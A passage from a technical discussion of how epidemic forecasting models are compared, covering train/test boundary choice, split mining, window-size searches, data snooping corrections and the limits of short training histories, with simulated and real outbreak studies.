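With 52 weeks of data, a later train/test boundary gives better-fitted models but leaves fewer weeks on which to compare them. The table gives rough numbers for this trade-off. Estimating five parameters from $t$ weeks increases the expected squared error by about $5/t$ of the variance of the noise that no model could predict, and by more than that when $t$ is small. The last column assumes that the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 25 deaths and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring weeks, as in the 20-week example in the previous section.

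| Boundary after week | Test weeks | Error added by estimation | Average lead needed for significance (deaths a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 39 | 38% | 13.4 |
| 26 | 26 | 19% | 16.2 |
| 40 | 12 | 13% | 23.1 |
| 46 | 6 | 11% | 30.6 |

Moving the boundary from week 26 to week 46 improves the fit a little and nearly doubles the lead a new model needs. Rolling origins ease the trade-off, because the boundary is only the first origin and the researcher refits the models as the data grow. But the earliest forecasts still come from poorly fitted models, and including them slightly changes the question from how the models do with 40 weeks of data to how they do with 13 weeks or more.

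In an epidemic, the boundary also determines which phase of the wave the models forecast. The invented series in the first section rises from 20 deaths to a peak of 130 in week 7 and falls to 40 in week 12. Suppose one forecaster repeats the last value and another continues the last weekly change, so that after a rise of 10 it forecasts a further rise of 10 each week. With a fixed split, their mean absolute errors over the remaining weeks are as follows.

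| Boundary after week | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 36.7 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 43.3 |
| Continue the last change | 138.3 | 82.0 | 27.5 | 3.3 |

Moving the boundary by one week, from the peak to the week after it, reverses the ranking. A researcher could defend either date.

### Split mining

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, worked out how split mining (reporting the most favourable of several boundaries) affects a significance test in a very simple case. Each observation is a constant plus noise, $y_t=\beta+\varepsilon_t$. One model forecasts each value as the average of all earlier values, $\bar y_{t-1}$, and the benchmark always forecasts zero. If $y_t$ were the weekly change in the logarithm of a case count, the benchmark would repeat the last count, and the other model would forecast that cases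 grow at their average past rate.

The researcher uses a fraction $\rho$ of the $n$ observations for the first fit and updates the average after each new observation, so this is rolling-origin evaluation with an expanding window. The statistic is the total reduction in squared error over the test period, divided by the estimated noise variance:

$$T(\rho)=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2}\sum_{t=\rho n+1}^{n}\left[y_t^2-(y_t-\bar y_{t-1})^2\right]$$

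If $\beta$ is zero and the series is long, $T(\rho)$ has the same distribution as

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\left(Z_1^2-Z_2^2\right)+\log\rho$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The $\log\rho$ term is negative and reflects the cost of estimation. An average of $t-1$ values adds $\sigma^2/(t-1)$ to the expected squared error, and over the test period these additions sum to about $\log(1/\rho)$ noise variances. The estimated model therefore loses on average when the true mean is zero, by 2.3 noise variances if the boundary lies at 10% of the series and by 0.1 if it lies at 90%.

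This distribution gives a valid p-value for any boundary the researcher fixes in advance. Hansen and Timmermann then considered a researcher who tries every boundary between 10% and 90% of the series and reports the smallest p-value. In 10,000 simulations in which the null hypothesis was true, a nominal 5% test rejected it 14.8% of the time, and a nominal 1% test did so 3.7% of the time. When the larger model had five extra parameters instead of one, the 5% test rejected it in 22% of simulations.

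Many of the false positives came from late boundaries. A researcher who tried only boundaries between 80% and 90% of the series still got a false positive more than 10% of the time, probably because late test periods overlap less. Moving the boundary from 10% to 20% of the series removes a ninth of the test data, whereas moving it from 80% to 90% removes half, which is closer to drawing a new sample.

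Epidemic studies often put the boundary in this range. Mahmud and colleagues put it at about 85% of the series in their Malaysian comparison, and the chickenpox study from Chongqing used 90%. These choices aren't evidence that the researchers tried other boundaries. But Hansen and Timmermann note that a research community can mine a boundary collectively, if many groups try different ones and the results influence what later researchers choose. This could have happened unintentionally with COVID-19, because many groups fitted models to the same national curves.

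A late boundary also makes real differences harder to detect. If the true mean is not zero, the signal in the standardised statistic is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. This factor is 0.95 for a boundary at 10% of the series, 0.71 at 50% and 0.32 at 90%. In their calculations, power fell steadily as the boundary moved later.

Their remedy is to compute the p-value at every boundary between 10% and 90%, take the smallest, and compare it with a threshold made stricter to account for the search. With one extra parameter, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% for significance at the 5% level and below 2.9% at the 10% level.

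They applied this to 1,020 months of US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. One model predicted returns from the default spread, the gap between the interest rates on riskier and safer corporate bonds. Its smallest p-value was 3.4%, which looks significant but rises above 10% after the correction. Another model used the dividend yield. Its smallest p-value was below 0.1%, and its advantage was still significant after the correction.

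A plot of the p-value against the boundary is informative even without the correction. For the default spread, p-values were consistently below 5% to 10% only if the test period began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. An epidemic forecaster could plot both models' errors against the boundary, which takes only more computing time. Readers would then see if a model has the lower error from one starting date but the higher error from most others.

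The exact percentages don't carry over to epidemics. Hansen and Timmermann study linear models fitted by least squares and scored by squared error, where the larger model contains the smaller one as a special case. They assume the relationships stay constant over time, and their thresholds hold for long series. An ARIMA model and a neural network usually aren't nested in this way, and an epidemic's growth rate changes within a single wave. The rate of false positives from split mining could therefore be higher or lower than 15%. The reversal at the peak in the invented series suggests it could be higher, because moving the boundary there changes the kind of forecasting problem as well as the sample.

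### Choosing the length of the estimation window

Forecasters who use a rolling window must also choose its length. In *Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, Inoue, Jin and Rossi illustrate the problem with inflation in 2014, which a forecaster might predict from the last 30 years of data or the last 10. A long window gives more precise estimates if the process is stable, but a short one discards outdated observations sooner, which could help after a new variant arrives.

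Searching over window sizes creates false positives much as searching over boundaries does. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, simulated series of 200 observations with no real effect. When the researcher tried every window size from 30 to 170 observations and reported the most favourable result, three kinds of nominal 5% test gave false positives between 17.5% and 25.3% of the time. With only five window sizes, the rate was still 13% to 14.5%.

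Using a single arbitrary window can also make a test miss a real difference. In another of their simulations, one model was better for the first 120 observations and no better after that. With a window of 20 observations, the test detected a difference in 69% of simulations. With a window of 160, the first forecast came after the advantage had ended, and the test detected a difference in 4% of simulations, no more often than when the models were equal throughout.

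Rossi and Inoue compute the test statistic for every window size from 15% to 85% of the sample, then use either the largest value or the average. When neither model is a special case of the other, significance at the 5% level requires the largest absolute value to exceed 2.75, instead of the usual 1.96, or the average of the absolute values to exceed 1.74.

Trying several windows and correcting for the search can still give more evidence than using a single window. In one study of monthly exchange rates, a model based on how central banks set interest rates was significantly better than a no-change forecast for 2 of 9 currencies when the window was 120 months. It was significantly better for 7 when the test used the largest statistic across windows and corrected for the search.

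The correction helps much less with short series. In simulations with 50 observations in total, the largest-value test for non-nested models was meant to reject a true null 5% of the time, but it did so 1.7% of the time at a horizon of one period and never at horizons of four and eight. A test that rejects this rarely would probably miss most real differences in a year of weekly epidemic data.

### Is it worth holding data out at all?

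All of these problems arise because the researcher splits the data. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) argued that researchers had misused the Diebold-Mariano test. It was meant for comparing forecasts, but much of the later literature uses it to compare models, by fitting them to part of a historical series and forecasting the rest as if it were unknown. He wrote that simpler and more compelling methods for comparing models use the full sample. For instance, a researcher could fit a small model and a larger one to all 52 weeks and test whether the extra parameters differ from zero, which leaves no boundary to choose.

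Holding data out has a measurable cost. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, showed that in large samples the out-of-sample statistic for nested models is a difference between two ordinary ones:

$$T(\rho)\approx W_n-W_{\rho n}+c\log\rho$$

$W_n$ is the Wald statistic computed from all $n$ observations, which measures how far the extra parameters are from zero. $W_{\rho n}$ is the same statistic computed from the initial training weeks alone, and $c$ is a constant that equals 1 in the simple example above. The out-of-sample test therefore subtracts the evidence in the training weeks.

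Suppose the average in that example lies three standard errors from zero over the whole series. Then $W_n=9$, and the full-sample p-value is 0.3%. If the evidence built up evenly, a boundary halfway through gives $W_{\rho n}=4.5$ and a p-value of about 0.8%, using the distribution of $T(\rho)$ given in the discussion of split mining. A boundary at 90% gives $W_{\rho n}=8.1$ and a p-value of about 6%, so the same data are significant at the 5% level with the early boundary but not with the late one.

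Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, nevertheless defended out-of-sample tests in a reply to Diebold, mainly because trying many models is less likely to produce a false winner in these tests. They simulated 50 observations that no predictor could explain, then searched for regression models that appeared to beat the correct model, which had no predictors. A single model with four predictors had a 5% chance of beating it by a set margin on the data used for fitting. On new data, a researcher had to try 4,845 models, every combination of four predictors out of 20, to have the same chance. When the researcher could choose from 25 predictors, the chance on the fitted data rose above 70%.

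The protection comes from the accuracy lost in estimating parameters, described above, which handicaps complicated models on new data. Clark and West (2005) remove this handicap in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*. If the small model is correct, the larger one adds noise by estimating parameters whose true value is zero, so they adjust its squared error downwards before testing. This makes sense when the question is whether the extra parameters are zero. But Hansen and Timmermann concede that their own argument for out-of-sample tests is weaker when the test compensates large models. It is also weaker if the researcher searches for a favourable train/test boundary.

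They also argue that forecasters want to know how a method would have performed in real time. A model with the right structure can still forecast a short series worse than its rival, and a health agency would care more about the worse forecasts than about the structure. Repeated forecasts can also show when a method worked and when it failed, whereas a single full-sample statistic averages those periods together.

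Diebold's objection is probably strongest when an epidemic study compares two regressions to draw a conclusion about a mechanism, such as whether school holidays matter. It is weaker when one of the models is a neural network, whose parameters are hard to count or test. Holding out data from a short series reduces power in both cases. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting performance on both the fitted and the held-out data, and they warn that a good out-of-sample result is more likely to be spurious if the model fitted its training data poorly.

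### How many forecasts a test period contains

A test period contains fewer forecasts at longer horizons. Suppose that the series has 52 weeks and the boundary comes after week 40. One-week forecasts made at the end of weeks 40 to 51 cover weeks 41 to 52, so there are 12 of them. Four-week forecasts can be scored only if they are made by the end of week 48, so there are 9. The four-week periods they span overlap, and only three of the forecasts, from weeks 40, 44 and 48, span separate periods.

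In general, $P$ test weeks give $P-h+1$ forecasts at horizon $h$, of which $P/h$, rounded down, are disjoint.

| Horizon (weeks) | Forecasts from 12 test weeks | Disjoint forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 |

The overlapping forecasts add little. Overlap gives the errors of a repeat-the-last-value forecast correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If the loss differentials had the same correlations, the nine forecasts would carry as much information as 2.6 independent ones. With squared errors the correlations would typically be weaker, about 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06, and the nine would be equivalent to about 3.6 independent forecasts. Testing so few forecasts is risky because the estimated variance can be negative, as Harvey and colleagues found. Their earlier small-sample correction would multiply the Diebold-Mariano statistic by 0.61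 here.

The model that does best in one-week forecasts, where the data are most plentiful, may not do best four weeks ahead, even in simple cases. Suppose that a count fluctuates around a constant average, with variance $s^2$ and a correlation of $\phi^h$ between values $h$ weeks apart. Repeating the last value has an expected squared error of $2s^2(1-\phi^h)$, while always forecasting the average has an expected squared error of $s^2$ at every horizon. Repeating the last value is therefore better only while $\phi^h$ is above one half.

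| Horizon (weeks), with $\phi=0.8$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 0.40$s^2$ | 0.72$s^2$ | 0.98$s^2$ | 1.18$s^2$ |
| Forecast the average | 1.00$s^2$ | 1.00$s^2$ | 1.00$s^2$ | 1.00$s^2$ |

The first forecaster, who uses only the last value, wins easily at one week and loses at four because the recent past is very informative about next week but less so about next month. This is also how Held and Meyer's historical forecast could beat their count model over 30 weeks despite losing badly at one week.

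Errors in the growth rate have a similar effect. Suppose a model starts at exactly the right level for an epidemic but overestimates its weekly growth rate by 0.05. Its forecast is about 5% too high after one week, 22% after four and 49% after eight. A second model that starts 10% too high but has the right growth rate stays 10% too high, so it loses at one week and wins at four. A claim that one model is better should therefore state the horizon, and reporting only the horizon where a model wins is the same kind of selection as split mining.

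### The best of ten models

The number of competing models matters too. In *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, White (2000) defined data snooping as using the same data more than once for inference or model selection. He considered this practically unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history of the phenomenon.

Suppose a researcher tries ten models, none of them better or worse than the baseline. Each model's average lead over the baseline differs from zero only by chance, with a standard error of 9.35 deaths a week, as in the 20-week example. If the ten leads are independent, the largest is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 14.4 deaths a week. The new model's lead in that example was 15, which would be an ordinary result for the best of these ten models.

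The leads will usually be correlated, because the same surprises affect every model and the researcher compares all the models with the same baseline. If every pair of leads has correlation $r$, the expected maximum is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. Even if the baseline and the ten models had independent errors of equal variance, the shared baseline would produce $r=0.5$, which lowers the expected maximum to 10.2 deaths. With $r=0.9$, which is plausible for ten versions of one model, it would be 4.6 deaths.

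| Models tried | Expected best lead, independent | Expected best lead, $r=0.5$ | Chance that at least one looks significantly better, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 11.9% |
| 10 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 22.4% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 12.3 | 39.7% |

These figures assume that all the models are equally accurate. In Hansen and Timmermann's simulation, it took thousands of models to produce a false win because each one lost accuracy by estimating useless parameters. The table therefore overstates the chance of a false win for a researcher who tries ten needlessly complicated models against a good baseline. It is more accurate if the ten are simple or the baseline is poor.

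White's reality check tests whether the best model's lead over a benchmark is larger than the search alone would produce. The null hypothesis is that no model in the set is more accurate than the benchmark. The researcher computes every model's average lead over the benchmark and keeps the largest, then builds many artificial test periods by drawing blocks of consecutive weeks at random from the real one. Each draw uses the same weeks for all the models to preserve the correlations between them. In each artificial period, the researcher subtracts each model's real average lead from its artificial one, which removes any true advantage, and records the largest result. The p-value is the share of artificial periods in which this result exceeds the largest real lead.

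The resulting threshold can be much higher than for a single model. With ten independent leads, the best has to be about 2.57 standard errors ahead to pass a one-sided 5% test, which is 24 deaths a week in the example. A single model named in advance would need a lead of 15.4 deaths a week. If the leads are correlated, the threshold for the best of ten is lower, and the resampling accounts for this automatically.

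Peter Hansen refined White's test in 2005. White's version compares the raw leads, so one model with erratic forecasts can dominate the maximum and hide a more reliable one. Hansen first divides each lead by its own standard error. He also reduces the influence of models that are clearly worse than the benchmark, because adding such models to the set can raise a good model's p-value in White's version.

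A different problem arises when two models are so similar that they would make the same errors if their parameters were known exactly. The loss differential then has almost no real variation, and Rossi and Inoue point out that the test statistic no longer follows the usual normal distribution. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, handle this by adding a random perturbation to both the numerator and the denominator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic. Their tests work for two or more models and don't require checking beforehand whether the models overlap.

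None of these procedures can extract more information than the test period contains. Twenty weeks contain only four separate five-week blocks, and if all the weeks come from one declining wave, every artificial test period will also consist of declining weeks. The reality check also has to include every model the researcher tried. If the published table shows three models but the researcher fitted thirty versions of them, a check on only the three would be too lenient.

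### Setting the boundary by the waves

Some researchers use the shape of the epidemic to set the train/test boundary. Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, which compares their own model, EpiNode, with a range of others using four simulated epidemics and US surveillance data on influenza-like illness. EpiNode combines neural networks with equations for how people move between being susceptible, infected and recovered.

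For a simulated epidemic with a single wave, they train on the first 10% of the series, so the models have to forecast through the peak and beyond. For repeated waves, they place the boundary after at least one complete cycle, typically near the start of a new wave. The boundary falls 60% of the way through a simulated seasonal series and 70% of the way through the influenza data.

The reasoning is sound because a boundary after the peak of a single wave would test only the decline, which is easier to forecast, and a model can't learn a seasonal cycle that is missing from its training data. The rule also limits split mining, because a researcher who follows it can't freely move the boundary to a week that favors a particular model.

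Placing the boundary "near the start" of a wave still leaves a choice of several weeks, and a boundary three weeks into the rise gives the models much more information than one three weeks before it. The training fraction can vary even within one paper. Su and colleagues train on 20% of a simulated single-wave epidemic when they demonstrate how simpler neural models fail, but on 10% in the main comparison.

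The rule also relies on hindsight. A forecaster mid-outbreak doesn't know when it will end, so cannot tell whether 10% or 40% of the series has passed. They may also recognise the start of a new wave only some weeks later. Researchers could instead set the boundary by something visible at the time, such as a fixed calendar week each autumn or the first week when cases pass a threshold.

A wave-based boundary doesn't increase the number of test waves either. The influenza data cover about 157 weeks, from week 30 of 2022 to week 30 of 2025. Training on the first 70% ends around the end of August 2024 and leaves 47 test weeks, which contain one winter. The researchers forecast all 47 weeks from this one origin and compute a single root mean squared error, which therefore combines horizons from one week to almost a year.

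Su and colleagues repeat the training with different random seeds and report the standard deviation of the error. This measures how much the result depends on chance in fitting the networks to the same weeks, but not how much the ranking would change with another boundary or another winter, which is the uncertainty that matters for a claim about future seasons. They also choose several of EpiNode's settings separately for each dataset by trying a grid of values. If they scored those values on the test weeks, the search would add the kind of selection described above. Searching within the training weeks would avoid this.

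The same boundary can also suit some places better than others. Su and colleagues show EpiNode's forecasts for all ten US health regions with the boundary at 70%. The forecasts match the peak after the boundary well in regions 4 and 6, and the main influenza result comes from region 4. The forecasts are less accurate around the surge after the boundary in regions 7 and 10. Su and colleagues attribute this to abrupt changes in peak size that barely appear in the training weeks.

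Applying the rule to each winter in turn would be more informative than applying it once. But the models need at least one full cycle for training, so three winters of data allow at most two test waves.

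## Short training histories and simulated epidemics

If the train/test boundary falls before an epidemic's first peak, the models train only on the rising part of one wave. Those weeks contain little information about when growth will slow, so models that fit them equally well can make very different forecasts for the rest of the epidemic. Much of the evidence for this comes from simulated epidemics, where the researcher knows the process that generates the counts and can run it repeatedly.

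### Why early counts fit many models

The logistic model is one of the simplest descriptions of an epidemic that grows and then burns out. Write $C$ for cumulative cases, $K$ for the final size and $r$ for the initial growth rate:

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=rC\left(1-\frac CK\right)$$

Cumulative cases $C$ grow at the relative rate $r(1-C/K)$, where $K$ is the final size. Until $C$ reaches 5% of $K$, this is within 5% of $r$, the rate of unlimited exponential growth. The final size affects the early counts only through that small slowdown.

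Suppose that two epidemics each start with 10 cases and grow at $r=0.5$ a week, so that cases double about every ten days. One will end with 10,000 cases and the other with 100,000. Solving the equation gives

$$C(t)=\frac{K}{1+(K/10-1)\,e^{-0.5t}}$$

and the following numbers of new cases in each week.

| Week | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final size 10,000 | 29 | 77 | 197 | 467 | 909 | 1,049 | 262 |
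| Final size 100,000 | 29 | 79 | 213 | 570 | 1,490 | 7,653 | 11,584 |

The smaller epidemic reaches 5% of its final size just before the end of week 8. In that week the two epidemics' counts differ by 16 cases, and Poisson noise in the counts would have a standard deviation of about 14. Even a forecaster who knew the growth rate and starting number exactly, and applied the best possible one-sided test to all eight weeks, would detect the difference only about a third of the time. In practice the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate. An epidemic with a final size of 100,000 and a growth rate of 0.495 would have 203 cases in week 8 and be within one case of the smaller epidemic in every earlier week.

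Suppose a researcher trains an exponential model and a logistic model on data through week 8, and the logistic model's fitted final size is 10,000. If the true final size is 10,000, the logistic model is exactly right, and the exponential model's forecast for week 10 is 25% too high. If the true final size is 100,000, week 10 has 570 cases, while the exponential model forecasts 584 and the logistic model forecasts 467. Which model forecasts better depends on the true final size, and the training weeks provide little information about it.

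Two more weeks of data would help a lot if Poisson variation were the only source of noise, because the gap in week 10 is more than four standard deviations. But if reporting errors made weekly counts vary by 20%, the gap would be only about one standard deviation.

*Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) proves that noise-free counts of new cases determine all the parameters of a generalised logistic model, including the epidemic's final size. The difficulty in estimating them comes from short, noisy histories.

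### How much history the parameters need

Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, varied the length of the training history. One of their models was a generalised logistic curve with a final size of 20,000. They simulated 500 noisy epidemics for each setting, fitted the model to the first 20, 30 and so on up to 90 time steps, and computed a 95% interval for each parameter. They measured uncertainty as the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end.

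The intervals for the growth parameters became narrow before the peak, with the upper end less than about 1.26 times the lower end. The ends of the interval for the final size were typically more than tenfold apart until the history reached 50 to 60 steps, near or beyond the peak. With noisier counts, uncertainty about the final size could increase as the curve started to bend, and it fell sharply only once the history included weeks after the peak.

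These conditions were favourable because the researchers fitted the same model that had generated the data. Even so, narrow intervals were sometimes misleading. Across all their models, 104 combinations of parameter and setting had narrow intervals with the longest training history, but 27 of those had intervals that contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

The same difficulty affects the SIR model, which moves people from susceptible to infected to removed (recovered or dead). With a transmission rate $\beta$ and a removal rate $\gamma$, early cases grow at the rate $\beta-\gamma$, and the basic reproduction number, the number of people each early case infects, is $\beta/\gamma$. Many pairs of rates have the same difference but different ratios. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) describes three epidemics that share a growth rate but have reproduction numbers of 1.5, 2.0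 and 2.5. In an SIR model, they would eventually infect about 58%, 80% and 89% of the population.

In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) fitted an SIR model to 1,000 noisy simulations with a true reproduction number of 3. Even with data running roughly to the peak, the estimates ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. They also calculated how far apart two sets of parameters must be for a test to distinguish them. With 20% noise and 60 days of data, which reach halfway to the peak, a test at the 5% level has only an even chance of rejecting an infectious period of 14 days when the true one is about 40. In their approximation, the smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of days. Halving it therefore requires four times as much data, and an epidemic may peak before then.

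Fits to real outbreaks show a similar pattern. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an SIR model with confinement to Spanish COVID-19 data up to 29 March 2020. The fit gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring a peak, but active cases peaked around 18 April. The government tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the forecast may have been reasonable when they made it. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size of the 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks in Brazil settled only when the data extended slightly past the turning point.

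Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, found that an outbreak's final size and reproduction number are often poorly identified, while its initial growth rate and the timing and height of its peak are better identified by the time it peaks.

A forecast for next week depends mostly on the current level and growth rate, which can be estimated from a short history, so reasonable models will often agree and their losses will differ little. A forecast for two months ahead depends on the epidemic's final size or a similar quantity. Models will differ widely at that horizon, but which one scores better from a single forecast origin before the peak is largely a matter of luck.

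A longer training history isn't always better in practice. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports lower errors from training on the latest period alone than on longer histories, across 190 weeks of COVID-19 in Ontario.

### Overfitting a short history

Flexible models are also prone to overfitting when the history is short. Consider an LSTM with one layer of 64 units and one input, such as last week's count. It has four internal components, and in each of them every unit has one weight for the input, 64 for the previous outputs of all the units, and one constant:

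$$4\times64\times(1+64+1)=16{,}896$$

A year and a half of weekly data has perhaps 70 observations, so the model has about 241 weights per observation. An ARIMA model might have five parameters in total.

However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how badly such a network will forecast. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, estimating 16,896 parameters from 70 observations would add about 241 times the noise variance to the expected squared error, but LSTMs do much better than that. In Mahmud and colleagues' Malaysian comparison, which had about 220 training days, the LSTM's root mean squared error was 14% above ARIMA's. The rule assumes that there are many more observations than parameters. It also assumes that the researcher estimates every parameter freely, which people who train neural networks have several ways to avoid.

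*Regularisation* adds a penalty for large weights. In the simplest case, a regression with one standardised predictor and $n$ observations, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the estimated coefficient by $n/(n+\lambda)$, and the coefficient counts as that fraction of a parameter. With $n = 70$ and $\lambda = 70$, it counts as half. A heavily penalised network with thousands of weights can therefore behave like a model with only a few.

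*Early stopping* is another way to limit overfitting. Training changes the weights in small steps, and the network usually fits broad patterns before it fits noise. The researcher sets aside some of the training history as validation data and stops training when the validation error no longer falls. This works well with plenty of data, but 14 validation weeks out of 70 may all come from one phase of one wave, so the stopping point depends on chance. If the researcher uses the test weeks instead, early stopping becomes a form of overfitting to the test data.

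The third way is to pool data from many places. *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data* (2026) trained models for Cyprus on Cypriot data alone and on Cypriot data pooled with data from other European countries. Pooling gave the best results. A seven-day input window did slightly better than 14 or 21 days with Cypriot data alone, but 14 days did best with pooled data, which suggests that the extra series let the models use a longer window without fitting noise. Pooling only the countries whose epidemics were correlated with Cyprus's did not consistently beat pooling all of them.

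When there are too few real series, researchers can pool simulated ones. Dudlev, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026) released 500,000 simulated outbreaks in *Reservoir* because real epidemic data are far too scarce to train large models. *Augmented data and neural networks for robust epidemic forecasting* (2025) uses epidemic equations to generate synthetic data for Italy's COVID-19 epidemic, then compares networks trained on these data with networks trained on the real counts alone. Its longer-range test uses only 30 days of real training history. Synthetic data can teach a network what epidemics generally look like, but they add no observations of the epidemic being forecast. If the simulator's parameters come from the same 30 days, the epidemic's final size remains uncertain.

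Avoiding overfitting also doesn't ensure a good forecast. *A data augmentation strategy for deep neural networks* (2025) notes that networks trained only on the available data can interpolate well within the observed period but struggle beyond it. When Su and colleagues simulated an epidemic with periodic waves, the LSTM's forecast flattened to near zero and missed every later wave. This failure seems to come less from memorising noise than from having too few waves in the training data to learn that they recur. Networks trained beforehand on many other series may be steadier. *EpiCastBench* (2026) found that they behaved consistently across epidemic datasets, while results from LSTMs varied noticeably more.

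### Five cholera models, each fitted to the others' data

With simulated data, a researcher can check whether the model that generated an epidemic also forecasts it best. Lee, Kelly and colleagues (2018) did this with five cholera models in *Model distinguishability and inference robustness in mechanisms of cholera transmission*. All five included infection from person to person and through contaminated water, but they differed in how people lose immunity, whether some infections are symptomless, and how the risk of infection rises with the dose of bacteria.

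One study simulated a 100-day epidemic from each of five models, then fitted all five models to each epidemic. All five fitted the complete epidemics well and scored almost the same on standard measures of fit. The best-fitting model was often not the one that had generated the data.

Noise with a standard deviation of 10% was added to the data, and each model was then fitted to the first 10, 30 or 50 days and used to forecast the rest.

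| Days of data | Result for the 25 forecasts |
|---|---|
| 10 | All poor |
| 30 | 1 captured the timing and size of the peak; 11 still projected exponential growth after day 100 |
| 50 | 16 roughly captured the decline |

With 30 days of data, only one forecast succeeded, and it came from the wrong model. A model in which infections rise in proportion to the bacteria in the water correctly forecast an epidemic simulated with a model in which that effect levels off. With 50 days of data, the true model still did not always forecast best. This happened even though the fitting procedure had the considerable advantage of starting its search from the true parameter values.

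Lee and colleagues' explanation for the early failures is much like the one in the logistic example. During exponential growth, the logarithm of the counts is close to a straight line, which two parameters can describe. Any of the models can fit that line, but the data do not determine their remaining parameters. The models could also agree with one another and still be wrong.

The models were easier to tell apart with three years of simulated daily data. The model that had generated the data then usually fit best, although models with the same pattern of immunity loss often fit nearly as well. Real three-year records would more often be weekly or monthly, which would make the models harder to tell apart.

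For the real cholera outbreak in Angola in 2006, all five models reproduced the curve well, but their estimates of the basic reproduction number ranged from 3.0 to 6.0. The model that clearly fitted best implied that the disease spread almost entirely through water. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations give reason to doubt that conclusion.

The counts of 1 in 25 and 16 in 25 are rough, because the 25 forecasts come from only five simulated epidemics and so are not independent, and because "roughly captured" is a judgement by eye. The finding that the true model can forecast worse than another model is better supported, since a few examples are enough to establish it.

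### Fourteen models on 324 simulated epidemics

Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2025), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, tested 14 models on far more epidemics, all simulated with CovaSim, a program that simulates the spread of a respiratory disease among individual people. They combined three values for each of four disease parameters with four patterns of mobility, including lockdowns and seasonal change, to produce $3^4\times4=324$ epidemics of 300 days. Every 20 days, the models forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead, for a total of 4,860 forecast points.

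Each of the 14 models, including the baseline that forecasts the average of the past seven days, ranked first at some points and last at others.

The rankings depended on the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects at that moment. The vector autoregression, which forecasts hospital numbers from recent hospital numbers, new infections and mobility, had an average rank of 2.6 when the reproduction number was between 1.2 and 3. Its average rank was 6.3, behind six other models, when the reproduction number was between 0.5 and 0.8. A mechanistic model that links transmission to mobility ranked best when the reproduction number was below 0.5, but seven models beat it when the number was between 1.2 and 3.

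The forecast horizon also mattered. The table gives average ranks by weighted interval score, rescaled so that 0 is the best possible and 1 the worst. The hospital SIR models add a compartment for hospital patients to the SIR model.

| Model | Type | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | Autoregressive | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| ARIMA | Autoregressive | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Linear regression on past values | Autoregressive | 0.47 | 0.57 |
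| Hospital SIR, recovery rate estimated | Mechanistic | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Hospital SIR, recovery rate fixed | Mechanistic | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| SEIR with mobility | Mechanistic | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Seven-day average | Baseline | 0.62 | 0.56 |

All the mechanistic models ranked better at 14 days than at 7, and the autoregressive models except the baseline ranked worse. Most shifts were small, but one hospital SIR model overtook ARIMA. The vector autoregression ranked first at both horizons.

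The choice of error measure also changed some rankings. At 14 days, exponential regression tied for the best average rank by root mean squared error (0.33) but came 11th of the 14 models by weighted interval score (0.54), because its intervals were sometimes far too wide.

In a study of a single epidemic curve, the result can therefore depend on which phase follows the training period. The vector autoregression would probably do better than the mobility model during a steep rise, and worse during a steep decline. Each result could be correct for its phase, but neither would support a general claim. Rolling origins within one phase would not help, since every origin would favour the same kind of model. A researcher with one complete wave could at least report the errors separately for the rise, the peak and the decline, though each part would contain very few independent forecasts.

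The effects of epidemic phase and history length are also hard to separate in these results. High transmission probably occurs more often near the start of an epidemic, when the models have few days of data. Some of the vector autoregression's advantage during high transmission could come from needing less history than the other models.

### Where simulated epidemics differ from real ones

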